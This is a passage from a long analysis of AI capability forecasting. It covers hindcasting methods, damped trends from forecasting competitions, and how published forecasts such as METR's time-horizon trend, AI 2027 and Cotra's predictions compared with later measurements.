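The timing also fits poorly with AI assistance as the only cause. The acceleration began around October 2025, and dprkay expects a better model to affect research only after a delay, perhaps three to six months for advances in pretraining. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. AI could still have become the main cause later, which would reconcile much of METR's account with nostalgebraist's.

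*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) notes that, in OpenAI's own data, researchers' use of coding tools had risen about 900% since July and code per contributor had also risen steeply, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should have produced a similar speed-up. But experiments need compute, which AI agents do not supply, and researchers with better tools might run more useful experiments without running more of them. The figures do show that code output is a poor measure of research progress.

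### Observations that would separate the explanations

The next year of AECI scores will narrow the possibilities. This table shows the points gained, starting from a pace of 30 points a year, about twice Anthropic's old pace.

| What happens to the pace | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Returns at once to the old pace | 7.5 | 15 |
| Stays doubled | 15 | 30 |
| Doubles again with every 30 points gained | 18 | 51 |

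After six months, a compounding trend is only about three points ahead of a steady one. dprkay found differences of 1.6 to 1.7 points between what seem to be versions of the same model, so a three-point lead would not be convincing evidence of compounding. After a year, the lead is 21 points. Saturated tests could hide part of that lead, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

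The slope alone will not identify the cause, because a return to the old pace could mean either that gains from reinforcement learning had run out or that AI's contribution to research had stopped growing. Pretraining loss is more informative, because AI that speeds up research in general should lower it, while more reinforcement learning does not. Faster declines in loss at both companies would favour AI assistance if they lasted long enough to exhaust any backlog of the kind gw suspects at OpenAI. Todd suggested in spring 2026 that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might instead have produced the apparent acceleration. Compute figures for each model would test that.

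Comparing tasks and companies would also help identify the cause. If gains appear only on tasks that a program can check, that would suggest reinforcement learning. If coding agents are the main cause, companies with similarly good agents should speed up at about the same time. If nostalgebraist is right, each company should speed up when it scales up reinforcement learning, regardless of which agents its staff use.

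A developer could also test AI's contribution directly by giving its newest agents to randomly chosen research teams and comparing their results with those of teams using older agents. Splitting computing power equally between the groups would stop the faster teams from using what the others need for their experiments. The developer would still have to convert the result into a forecast, because on Cotra's figures even a tenfold speed-up for researchers only about doubles the pace of progress.

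## Testing the method on data held back

Testing a trend against new models may take a year to give a clear answer, but a hindcast gives some evidence at once. The forecaster picks an earlier date, makes a forecast using only the data up to then, and compares it with the measurements that followed.

### Running a hindcast

The forecaster fits a curve to the earliest points, forecasts the later ones and records the errors. The forecaster then adds the next point to the training data and repeats the process until no later points remain. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, explains that this is safer than splitting the data once, because with a single split, one outlier or sudden shift can let a poor method beat a better one.

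Forecasters usually score a method by its root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. The score should cover a horizon chosen in advance, such as all forecasts up to six months ahead. Methods often rank differently at different horizons, so an analyst who checks every horizon first can pick one where a preferred method ranks best. The test should also compare the trend line with a "no change" forecast, which repeats the last measurement. A trend line that can't beat it has no value as a forecast.

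METR's revised estimates for six record-setting models are enough for a small hindcast that starts with the first four (two versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3). The fitted line and the random walk both use the logarithms of the models' time horizons.

| Forecast (minutes) | No change | Fitted line | Random walk with drift | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, from data up to o3 | 121 | 151 | 204 | 214 |
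| Claude Opus 4.5, from data up to GPT-5 | 214 | 303 | 357 | 320 |
| Root mean square error (doublings) | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.12 | |

Both trend methods beat "no change", and the random walk did best. But there were only two forecasts, so a different result for GPT-5 could have reversed the ranking of the two trend methods. The line was too low for GPT-5 mainly because o3 was already well above it.

The example also gives the forecaster data that nobody had at the time, because METR did not publish these estimates until January 2026. On the original tasks, a line through the same four models predicts 117 minutes for GPT-5, compared with a measured 138. That error is 0.23 doublings, less than half the 0.51 from the revised data. A strict hindcast would use the estimates available on each forecast date.

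### Few tests, and overlapping ones

METR's revised data contain 11 record-setting models. If the first fit uses five of them, the forecaster can predict the other six, then the remaining five after adding the next model, and so on, making 21 forecasts in total. Only six measurements are available to check them. Six of the forecasts are for the last model, and if it is unusually strong, all six will probably be too low. The fits also overlap because they all include the first five models.

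Short runs of data allow few independent tests, and long forecast horizons allow even fewer. Three years of data, with the first year reserved for fitting, allow one two-year forecast, or many that cover nearly the same two years. More frequent releases within those years would add forecasts but hardly any independent tests.

Short horizons allow more tests, but they are a poor test of long-range accuracy. Suppose one curve doubles every 131 days, while another takes 131 days to double the first time and 10% less time for each later doubling. After six months they differ by less than a tenth of a doubling, which the scatter in the data would hide. After three years, the steady curve has doubled 8 times and the accelerating one 17 times.

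### Eight curves on four AI measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran the most thorough hindcast of AI capability trends. Its four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices it built, one from several mathematics tests and the other from the coding test WeirdML V2. Both new indices use a version of the ECI's formula and the same scale.

The researchers compared eight curves:

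- a single straight line;
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest;
- a line with at most one bend;
- a line whose slope grows with the logarithm of time;
- a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

The first fit used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Those dates gave each curve at least four or five points. Each fit produced a forecast of all the later data, and each new fit added one observation.

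They chose errors within six months as the main score before comparing the curves. This mattered because they had many scores to choose from. They calculated errors at five horizons and prepared the data in four ways: record-setters only, main numbered releases only, the best score available each day, and daily values interpolated between records. The last version prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. For the first two versions, they averaged errors both by release and by day. These choices gave 30 possible rankings of the eight curves for each measure.

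Separate lines for reasoning and other models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Several accelerating curves forecast almost as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A single straight line did best on WeirdML. The broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

To check how stable the rankings were, Epoch AI removed one observation at a time, or a block of 10% of the daily values, and ranked the curves again. A curve counted as "best-performing" if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 11 observations, one trial is about 9% of the total, so a curve had to beat the overall winner only once to qualify. Epoch AI calls the check approximate and does not treat it as a formal statistical test.

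Hindsight probably influenced the choice of the winning curve. No reasoning model existed in June 2024, so a forecaster then had no data for the second line and little reason to plan for one. Holding back later measurements keeps analysts from fitting a curve to them, but they can still propose a curve that suits the whole chart if they have seen it. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using separate lines now than for the claim that anyone could have forecast the acceleration.

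The candidates also did not include an S-curve or "no change". Epoch AI allowed the smooth curves only to accelerate or stay straight, though the bent line and the separate lines could slow down. The study therefore tested for acceleration but did not compare it with an approaching plateau.

Separating a one-time jump from a steeper slope affects forecasts. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. The record's average rise of 16.6 points a year since April 2024 includes the jump when reasoning models arrived. Extending a rate of 16.6 points a year instead of 14 for two years would add about five points to the forecast.

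WeirdML may also contain a jump. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a post by the test's creator, converts its scores to human working time and finds a doubling about every five months. The horizon tripled from 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 6.2 hours for o1-preview in September. It then took 17 months to grow sixfold, to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or one doubling every six and a half months. This looks more like a jump than a lasting acceleration. But the early estimates are very uncertain (GPT-4's interval is 4 to 51 minutes), so the simple line remains a reasonable choice.

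### The costs of 53 technologies

Forecasters in other fields can run the same test on many series. Farmer and Lafond used yearly costs for 53 technologies. Most were chemicals, but they also included transistors, solar panels, televisions and milk. They took six consecutive years of data, calculated the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, and extended that trend from the sixth year's value. Repeating this from every possible starting year gave 8,212 hindcasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less.

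They divided each error by the typical scatter of that technology's yearly changes, so that they could pool errors for milk and transistors in one test. For a random walk whose trend is estimated from five past changes, the expected squared error h years ahead is proportional to h + h²/5. The typical error should therefore be 2.9 times as large at five years as at one, 5 times at ten and 9 times at twenty.

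The errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted at every horizon, so intervals based on the formula would need to be about 40% wider. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation in the yearly changes.

They allowed for this with one extra parameter, θ, which is zero when the changes are independent. They chose a value of 0.63 to fit the errors, and it matched them well at nearly all horizons up to 20 years, but direct estimates from the separate series averaged only about 0.25. Fitting one parameter to 20 horizons at once is still a demanding test, because a wrong formula could easily have matched some horizons and missed others.

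If editing times had the same autocorrelation, the random-walk interval for mid-2027 would widen from ±0.77 to about ±1.0 seconds per word. With a central forecast of one second per word, the interval would run from nearly zero to about 2 seconds, and the upper end is close to the 2022 level.

Overlap was a problem here too, since a single long series can supply hundreds of related forecasts. To deal with it, Farmer and Lafond simulated artificial cost series with the same lengths, average changes and scatter as the real ones, ran all the hindcasts on them, and repeated this thousands of times. The spread of the simulated results shows how far the real errors could differ from the formula by chance. A forecaster with one short AI series can use the same procedure, but will usually find that chance could explain a wide range of results.

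Forecast errors fell as Farmer and Lafond increased the number of past changes used from 4 to 16, roughly as errors would if each technology had a constant average pace. Cost trends did sometimes change, but not often or sharply enough for older data to make the forecasts worse. By contrast, forecasts of METR's time horizon from the long record would have missed the faster growth since 2024.

The selection of technologies probably made trends look somewhat more dependable than they were. Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that showed no clear improvement over their whole history, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster with only the first six years of data could not have known which technologies to leave out. Even among the 53 technologies they kept, progress at long horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although the difference was not statistically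 significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

### Yearly series in forecasting competitions

The M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, test methods on an even larger scale. The organisers collect series from business, economics and demography, hold back the latest values and score entrants' forecasts of them. Entrants forecast yearly series six years ahead. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) lists 181 yearly series in the first competition, 645 in the third (M3) and 23,000 in the fourth (M4). *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) reports that the shortest yearly series in M4 had only 13 values for fitting, about as many as a typical AI frontier series.

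A plain trend did badly on the yearly series in M4. *Framework for Comparing Accuracy of Time-Series Forecasting Methods* (Sekitani and Murakami, 2022) compared 31 methods on M4, and the table gives four of its results for the yearly series. The results are percentage errors, which divide each miss by the average of the forecast and the actual value.

| Method | Average error, yearly M4 series |
|---|---|
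| No change | 16.34% |
| Holt's linear trend | 16.35% |
| Damped trend | 15.20% |
| Theta | 14.36% |

Holt's method extends a straight line but updates its height and slope after each observation, giving more weight to recent data. On this score it did no better than repeating the last value. The result is worse than it looks, because the score penalises forecasts that are too high less than those that are too low by the same amount. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 120 has an error of 18% and a forecast of 80 has an error of 22%. Holt's method did somewhat better than repeating the last value on the competition's other score, which compares errors with the typical past change. The damped trend and Theta methods beat both of these forecasts on both scores.

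Theta, which had the best overall accuracy in M3, also forecasts a weaker trend than the data contain. It fits a straight line to the whole series, then projects forward from a smoothed recent level at half the line's slope. Castle and colleagues built a simpler version that adds half the average past step to the latest value, with a small correction for the last error. It used logarithms for most series and reduced the error on yearly M4 data to 13.55%. They call the halving arbitrary, but their first forecasting principle is to dampen trends and growth rates.

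Small differences between methods are unreliable even with hundreds of series. In the M3 yearly data, a version of Theta that uses logarithms had an error of 16.00%, compared with 16.10% for the simplified method. When Castle and colleagues removed the last observation from each series, the simplified method had the lower error, 15.61% compared with 15.91%. Trends also help less in some fields than in others. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* reports that few methods beat a forecast of "no change" on 518 yearly tourism series.

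### The damped trend

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, introduced a version of Holt's method whose slope shrinks with each step into the future:

forecast h steps ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × slope

The damping factor φ normally lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the forecast is a straight line, and at 0 it is flat. For values in between, the forecast curves towards a limit of level + slope × φ/(1 − φ).

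In the editing-time example, the method starts from a level of 2.1 seconds at the start of 2022 and a slope of −0.2 seconds a year. With φ at 0.9, the forecast falls by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 seconds in the first year, 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.162 seconds in the second, and 0.729 × 0.2 ≈ 0.146 seconds in the third.

| | Plain line | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year (seconds) | 1.90 | 1.92 | 1.94 |
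| After 2 years (seconds) | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.81 |
| After 3 years (seconds) | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.71 |
| Reaches 1 second | mid-2027 | end of 2030 | never |
| Limit (seconds) | none | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The three forecasts are still close after two years, but the projected dates differ widely. The limits come only from φ and the latest slope and don't take reading speed into account, which is why the limit for φ = 0.9 is an impossible 0.3 seconds.

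Gardner and McKenzie tested the method on the 1,001 yearly, quarterly and monthly series of the first M competition. Damping reduced the average percentage error from 18.1% to 16.2%. The improvement was negligible at short horizons and grew at longer ones, reaching about three percentage points 18 steps ahead. The median error fell only from 8.8% to 8.4%, which suggests that damping helped mainly by preventing some very large errors.

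Damping the trend barely improved forecasts for the yearly series in a subset of 111 series examined more closely. Most of these yearly series had a strong trend, and the fitting procedure damped only about a fifth of them. A rival method that damped every series produced forecasts well below the data when the trend was strong. The 7% reduction in M4's yearly error is therefore an average for a particular mixture of strong and weak trends.

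The data do not always determine how much damping to use. Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, refitted the method to the M3 series. It damped 71% of the yearly series when they estimated the starting level and slope from the first five values, but 57% when they used all the values available for fitting. Someone forecasting AI capabilities from eight points cannot expect to estimate φ well if the way the starting values are estimated can determine whether a trend continues or fades in a series of 14 or more values. It is more honest to try two or three values of φ and report the resulting dates than to rely on the best fit.

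### Applying these results to AI

The competitions measure average performance across thousands of series that nobody chose for their trends. A forecaster usually extends an AI series because its past growth looked striking, and part of that growth may be luck. Suppose 20 capability measures all grow by two doublings a year, and four noisy points per measure give each estimated slope a standard error of 0.45. On average, the steepest of the 20 estimates will be about 2.8 doublings a year, 40% above the true rate. Later growth on that measure will probably be slower than the estimate, even if AI progress continues unchanged.

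This is a reason to reduce the slope once, as Theta does, but not to reduce it further every year. The size of the cut should depend on how noisy the series is and how many other series the forecaster passed over. A measure chosen before its results were known doesn't need this correction.

A strong trend is a reason to damp less. Castle and colleagues simulated the yearly M4 series using average growth of about 3% a year and random shocks at least twice that size. The trend across the six METR models in the hindcast above rose by about 2.7 doublings a year, roughly four times the scatter around the fitted line. This data is much more like the strongly trending yearly series on which damping barely improved the forecasts.

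Technology costs offer a closer comparison than most economic data, but AI is an extreme case even among technologies. DNA sequencing improved fastest in Farmer and Lafond's collection, with its cost falling by about 57% a year. On a logarithmic scale, METR's time horizon has grown more than twice as fast as that since 2023. Technologies that improved faster also had more scatter, and DNA sequencing's yearly changes varied by about as much as their average. Farmer and Lafond's method of calculating intervals may work for AI, but the scatter has to be estimated from AI data.

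Damping does the most harm when growth is speeding up. Gardner and McKenzie cap φ at 1 because larger values make the forecast accelerate without end, which they consider dangerous in an automatic system. The cap is sensible for forecasting thousands of sales series, but it rules out the acceleration that Epoch AI found on three of its four measures. In the hindcast of METR's models, halving the random walk's growth gives 157 minutes for GPT-5 and 276 for Claude Opus 4.5, both too low. The error of this damped forecast is 0.35 doublings, almost three times that of the undamped random walk.

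How much to damp the next forecast depends on what caused the recent acceleration. If reinforcement learning raised the pace temporarily, the latest slope needs damping most, but if AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, any damping would be a mistake. A method's past errors can't distinguish these cases, because both fit the same history.

Pooling hindcasts from many AI measures, as Farmer and Lafond did for technologies, would show how often capability trends have faded. The benchmarks behind the ECI could supply the series, but they cover many of the same models, so the forecast errors would not be independent. Saturation is also a problem, because a trend that fades near a test's maximum score is weak evidence that progress has slowed.

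Another option is to average several forecasts. *The M4 Competition*, the organisers' report, found that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical approaches. For example, extending Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3-hour horizon by three years gives about 1,750 hours with the undamped trend since 2023, and about 590 with yearly damping at φ = 0.9. Their average on the logarithmic scale is about 1,000 hours. Averaging limits the error if one forecast is badly wrong, but if growth speeds up, both forecasts and their average will be too low.

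## How published extrapolations of AI capability turned out

Whoever makes a hindcast may already have seen the data it is meant to predict, so a forecast published in advance is a fairer test. Several such forecasts for AI are now due or can be checked against recent measurements. Most, but not all, predicted slower progress than occurred.

### Before 2025: computer Go and the MATH test

Two early cases are now history, because AI passed the levels in question years ago.

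Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, gathered performance records for six fields, including the board game Go, in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She found that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth. Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, a stone being the unit of a weaker player's head start. Grace did not forecast when a program would beat the best humans, but the trend implies a rough date. In March 2013, the program Crazy Stone beat the veteran professional Yoshio Ishida with a head start of four stones. At one stone a year, programs would have matched him in about 2017 and the strongest active players somewhat later.

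DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* records that AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, in May 2017. The linear extrapolation's forecast was therefore a year or more too late.

AlphaGo combined new neural networks with much more computing power, and Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* stresses the hardware. On the Elo scale, which converts rating differences into chances of winning, DeepMind rated AlphaGo about 250 points above Crazy Stone when it ran on one graphics processor, and about 1,200 points above it with 176. The networks made that hardware useful, but extending the old trend line also meant assuming that nobody would suddenly spend far more on a Go program. The line was also less reliable than three decades of data suggest. AI Impacts quotes the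 Go programmer David Fotland's warning that the early ratings are poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments.

The second case relied on forecasters' judgment rather than fitted lines. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022.

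The two MATH forecasts fit one S-curve. If the score rises from 7% to 52% over four years and the odds of a correct answer grow at a constant rate, the score after one year is about 13%, in line with the one-year forecast. The forecasters had in effect assumed steady progress, but almost all of the progress they expected in four years came in one. Google had trained Minerva further on scientific and mathematical text and used the most common of its many answers to each problem. The earlier score reflected neither technique.

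In his follow-up, *AI forecasting* (2023), Steinhardt writes that the results were in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, and that he and other experts had also underestimated progress. On a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering, however, progress was slower than forecast. The contest's software may have made the forecasters' ranges too narrow, since it limited how wide a distribution they could enter on some questions.

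### A two-step forecast for the start of 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a hindcast to choose among six ways of predicting the best score on a benchmark. Two predict the score directly from the release date or from the computing power used in training. The other four first predict a general measure of capability with a straight line, then convert it to a score with an S-curve.

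They tried two general measures. Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. PC-1 is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. They split 38 models into four groups by release date and predicted each later group from the earlier ones.

| Steps | Typical error from computing power (points) | Typical error from release date (points) |
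|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The path from date through PC-1 did best. Pimpale and colleagues still used Elo because nearly every leading public model had an Elo rating, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed for PC-1.

The hindcast was a limited test of the later forecast. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, whereas the forecast extended 11 months ahead. The hindcast also used question-answering benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, while the forecast was for agents that write code or break into computer systems.

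"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It predicted 87% with the best available agent software and 54% with the paper's own simple software. The forecasts differ because the software greatly affects the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple software and 62% with the best public software.

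Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November 2025, six points below the higher forecast. Pimpale and colleagues expected 90% by about March 2026, so the log-odds on their curve rose by roughly 0.15 a month. At that rate, gaining six points near the top of the scale takes about three months.

On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, their forecast of 66% was instead too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the result at the end of 2025 as 82%. By the same calculation, progress was about six months ahead of the forecast.

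Both forecasts used the same line from release date to Elo. If the only error were that this line was too steep or too shallow, both should have missed in the same direction, but they didn't. At least part of the error must therefore come from the second step, which converts a rating into a score on a particular test. For Cybench, a likely reason is that developers had put little effort into getting good results, as Pimpale and colleagues noted at the time. When that happens, early scores understate what models can do, and scores rise quickly once developers try harder.

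The assumed ceiling of 100% for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high. If faulty tasks limited even a perfect agent to 93% and the rest of the curve stayed the same, a forecast of 87% would fall to about 81%.

The third forecast was for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 is the expert baseline. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 0.73 in January 2026. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, forecasters in a separate survey expected AI to close most of the gap to the best observed human score during 2025, and Epoch AI found them "basically right". The forecast of 0.73 was therefore almost certainly too low. It was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval for reaching the expert baseline that ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

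### METR's trend one year on

METR's March 2025 trend can be checked at several dates. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour on the revised task set. The table projects that horizon forward using the paper's seven-month doubling time and a faster four-month one.

| Date | Seven-month doubling (hours) | Four-month doubling (hours) | Measured (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
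| August 2025 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 (GPT-5) |
| November 2025 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.3 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 3.3 | 8 | about 12 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 8 | 38 | about 40 (GPT-6 Astra and others, new tasks) |

After one year, the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of almost four. The test was nearly saturated by then, but the trend was too low whatever the exact figure for Claude Opus 4.6. Even the bottom of the model's interval, 5.3 hours, is well above the 3.3 hours the trend predicted, and so is the estimate of just over 7 hours without the public tasks. The new pace is much less certain. Twelve hours implies a doubling every 3.3 months, and seven hours implies one every 4.3 months.

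Part of the gap comes from the change of tasks in January 2026. The seven-month trend predicted 1.7 doublings over the year, and 3.6 were measured. If Costa's estimate of the stretch also holds at longer horizons, the figure on the original tasks would have been about 3.0. On that estimate, the new scale accounts for about a third of the gap and the slope for the rest.

The slope was too low because it averaged six years of progress, including the slower years before 2024. Kwa and colleagues reported in their announcement that models from 2024 and 2025 alone suggested a faster trend, under which AI would complete month-long tasks about two and a half years sooner. Preferring the longer record was reasonable because the faster trend was based on very few data points, but the faster trend forecast progress better.

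The paper forecasts that models will reach a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031, and that period has not begun. Models had reached about 40 hours by November 2026, which is 2.1 doublings short of one month. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports, they would reach one month in mid-2027. At the old seven-month doubling time, they would reach it in early 2028, still before the forecast range begins. Reaching it as late as October 2028 would require progress to slow to one doubling every 11 months.

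Even if the human times were far too high, the forecast could be right only if progress also slowed. If all task lengths were too high by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the current horizon would be about 17 hours. Models would then reach a one-month horizon in late 2027 at the recent pace, or around October 2028 at the old one.

The meaning of a one-month time horizon is less clear than it was in 2025. Cotra argues that long projects divide into parts much more easily than short tasks do. A team can split up a month of software work, but several people can't usefully share the fixing of one bug. If most long projects are bundles of tasks lasting a week or two, agents that can do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, and they would reach the later thresholds at almost the same time. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month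 project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Suitable month-long tasks may also be hard to find, because METR's definition excludes work that people can trivially split up.

### Two forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The forecast started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of just under five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24 because recent growth might be faster. The forecast's 20th percentile was 15 hours and its 80th was 40.

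Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours with ten months of the forecast period left. Of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed more than 100 hours, but warned that METR might be unable to measure it.

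The latest measured horizon, about 40 hours in November, was 0.7 doublings above the first forecast and 1.3 below the second. Six more weeks at the current pace would bring it to about 50 hours at the end of the year, roughly halfway between the forecasts on a logarithmic scale. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, the first forecast required a doubling every 5.7 months and the second required one every 3.0 months. The observed doubling time was about 3.9 months, although METR changed its tasks during the year.

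Cotra was right that 24 hours was too low, but it now looks too low by only about one doubling, and the correction was about two. The correction also relied heavily on a single, very uncertain measurement. Forecasters who update on each new record risk going from underestimating progress to overestimating it, especially when the test is nearly saturated.

A forecast that misses its date may be only slightly too early. GPT-5 fell well short of the eight-hour horizon that Greenblatt had thought possible by August 2025, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed it in February 2026.

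### The AI 2027 curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, projected that the length of software tasks AI can complete with 80% success would grow faster than exponentially. Fewer than ten years of time-horizon data were available, so this projection depended largely on the argument that longer tasks would become progressively easier to reach.

The first results were below the curve. In August, tdo (2025) posted METR's figures for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*. GPT-5's time horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, and the previous record was 20. A reader replied that the curve showed four hours at the end of the year, which would have required almost a tenfold increase in less than five months. Another pointed out that the scenario had SWE-bench Verified at 85% by the end of August, while the best score at the time was 75%.

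In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so this figure comes from averaging within categories first. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

They then used the 65% to revise their dates. The scenario has AI advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. This is also an extrapolation, because it assumes that real progress will continue at 65% of the scenario's pace. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

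The result for 2026 depends on the measure. Naam compared the scenario's curve with data from inside AI companies, again at 80% success. The scenario's task lengths were 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times Google's. For horizons converted from ECI scores, the ratios were 33 and 41, so the gap was smaller by a factor of about three, or roughly one and a half doublings.

The best model from any company was closer to the *AI 2027* curve. Naam's conversion puts its time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, or 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate. If the comparisons use the same internal estimate, that model was about level with the curve. The conversion probably overstates the horizon, because METR measured only about 40 hours at 50% success two months later, and horizons at 80% have usually been several times shorter. METR's series also gives little support to the curve's shape,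 since the time horizon doubled about every 3.7 months from February to November 2025 and about every 4.1 months over the following year.

For real work, Naam's ratios imply that OpenAI's models managed internal tasks of about 12 minutes at 80% success, and Google's managed tasks of about nine minutes. An analyst who accepts this measure would say the curve was wrong by a factor of a hundred, mostly because benchmark tasks are tidier than office work.

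By contrast, Mowshowitz judges that the doubled pace of progress METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Cotra also thinks a naive reading of METR's report points to shorter timelines than the scenario's authors have projected. So the scenario may have overestimated how quickly task lengths would grow in 2025, while expecting AI to speed up research later than it actually did.

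The AI Futures Project has since become more critical of time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes "huge weaknesses" in using them to predict when an AI that could replace a company's programmers will arrive. It is unclear what horizon such an AI would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend should bend upwards, and different choices can produce vastly different dates.

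One wrong assumption can have the same effect in a much more elaborate model. In 2020, Cotra forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI. According to Scott Alexander's review, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing power but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they actually improved by about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate compounds to a fourfold gain and the actual rate to more than 200-fold. The assumption came mainly from the OpenAI study of image recognition that Translated also cited. Image recognition was an easier problem, and researchers had already found many of the simple improvements.

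### Comparing the errors

The table gives the most likely main source of each error. "Slope" means the pace was wrong, "shape" means the type of curve was wrong, and "measure" means the numbers did not represent what the forecast was about.

| Forecast | Forecast value | Outcome | Direction | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go trend, 2013 (history) | Level with a veteran professional in about 2017 | Beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Too slow | Slope |
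| Cotra, 2020 (history) | Algorithms improve 30% a year | About 200% | Too slow | Measure |
| MATH contest, 2021 (history, judgment) | 13% in June 2022 | 50% | Too slow | Slope |
| Pimpale and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 87% in January 2026 | 81% | Too fast | Shape |
| Pimpale and colleagues, Cybench | 66% in January 2026 | 82% | Too slow | Measure |
| Kwa and colleagues | One-month horizon in late 2028 to early 2031 | On course for 2027 | Too slow | Slope |
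| *AI 2027* | 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025 | 25 minutes in August 2025 | Too fast | Shape |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 in November | Too slow | Slope |
| Cotra, March 2026 | More than 100 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 in November | Too fast so far | Slope |

Six of the nine forecasts were too slow, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often such forecasts are. The last four all concern time horizons, so one acceleration in 2024 affects several of them. Famous forecasts are also a selected sample. People retell the MATH contest because the miss was so large, and few would remember a forecast of 13% if the result had been 15%. The table also omits forecasts that have not come due, such as Translated's original one.

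A set of questions fixed in advance gives a fairer sample because it includes unsurprising results too. Epoch AI reviewed such a set for 2025, in which the forecasts were again based on judgment. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified. They clearly underestimated progress on Cybench, where they expected 62%, slightly below Pimpale and colleagues' 66%, and models reached 82%.

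On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60%. The review first gave the result as 66.3%, but a correction after publication raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error to 12.6 percentage points.
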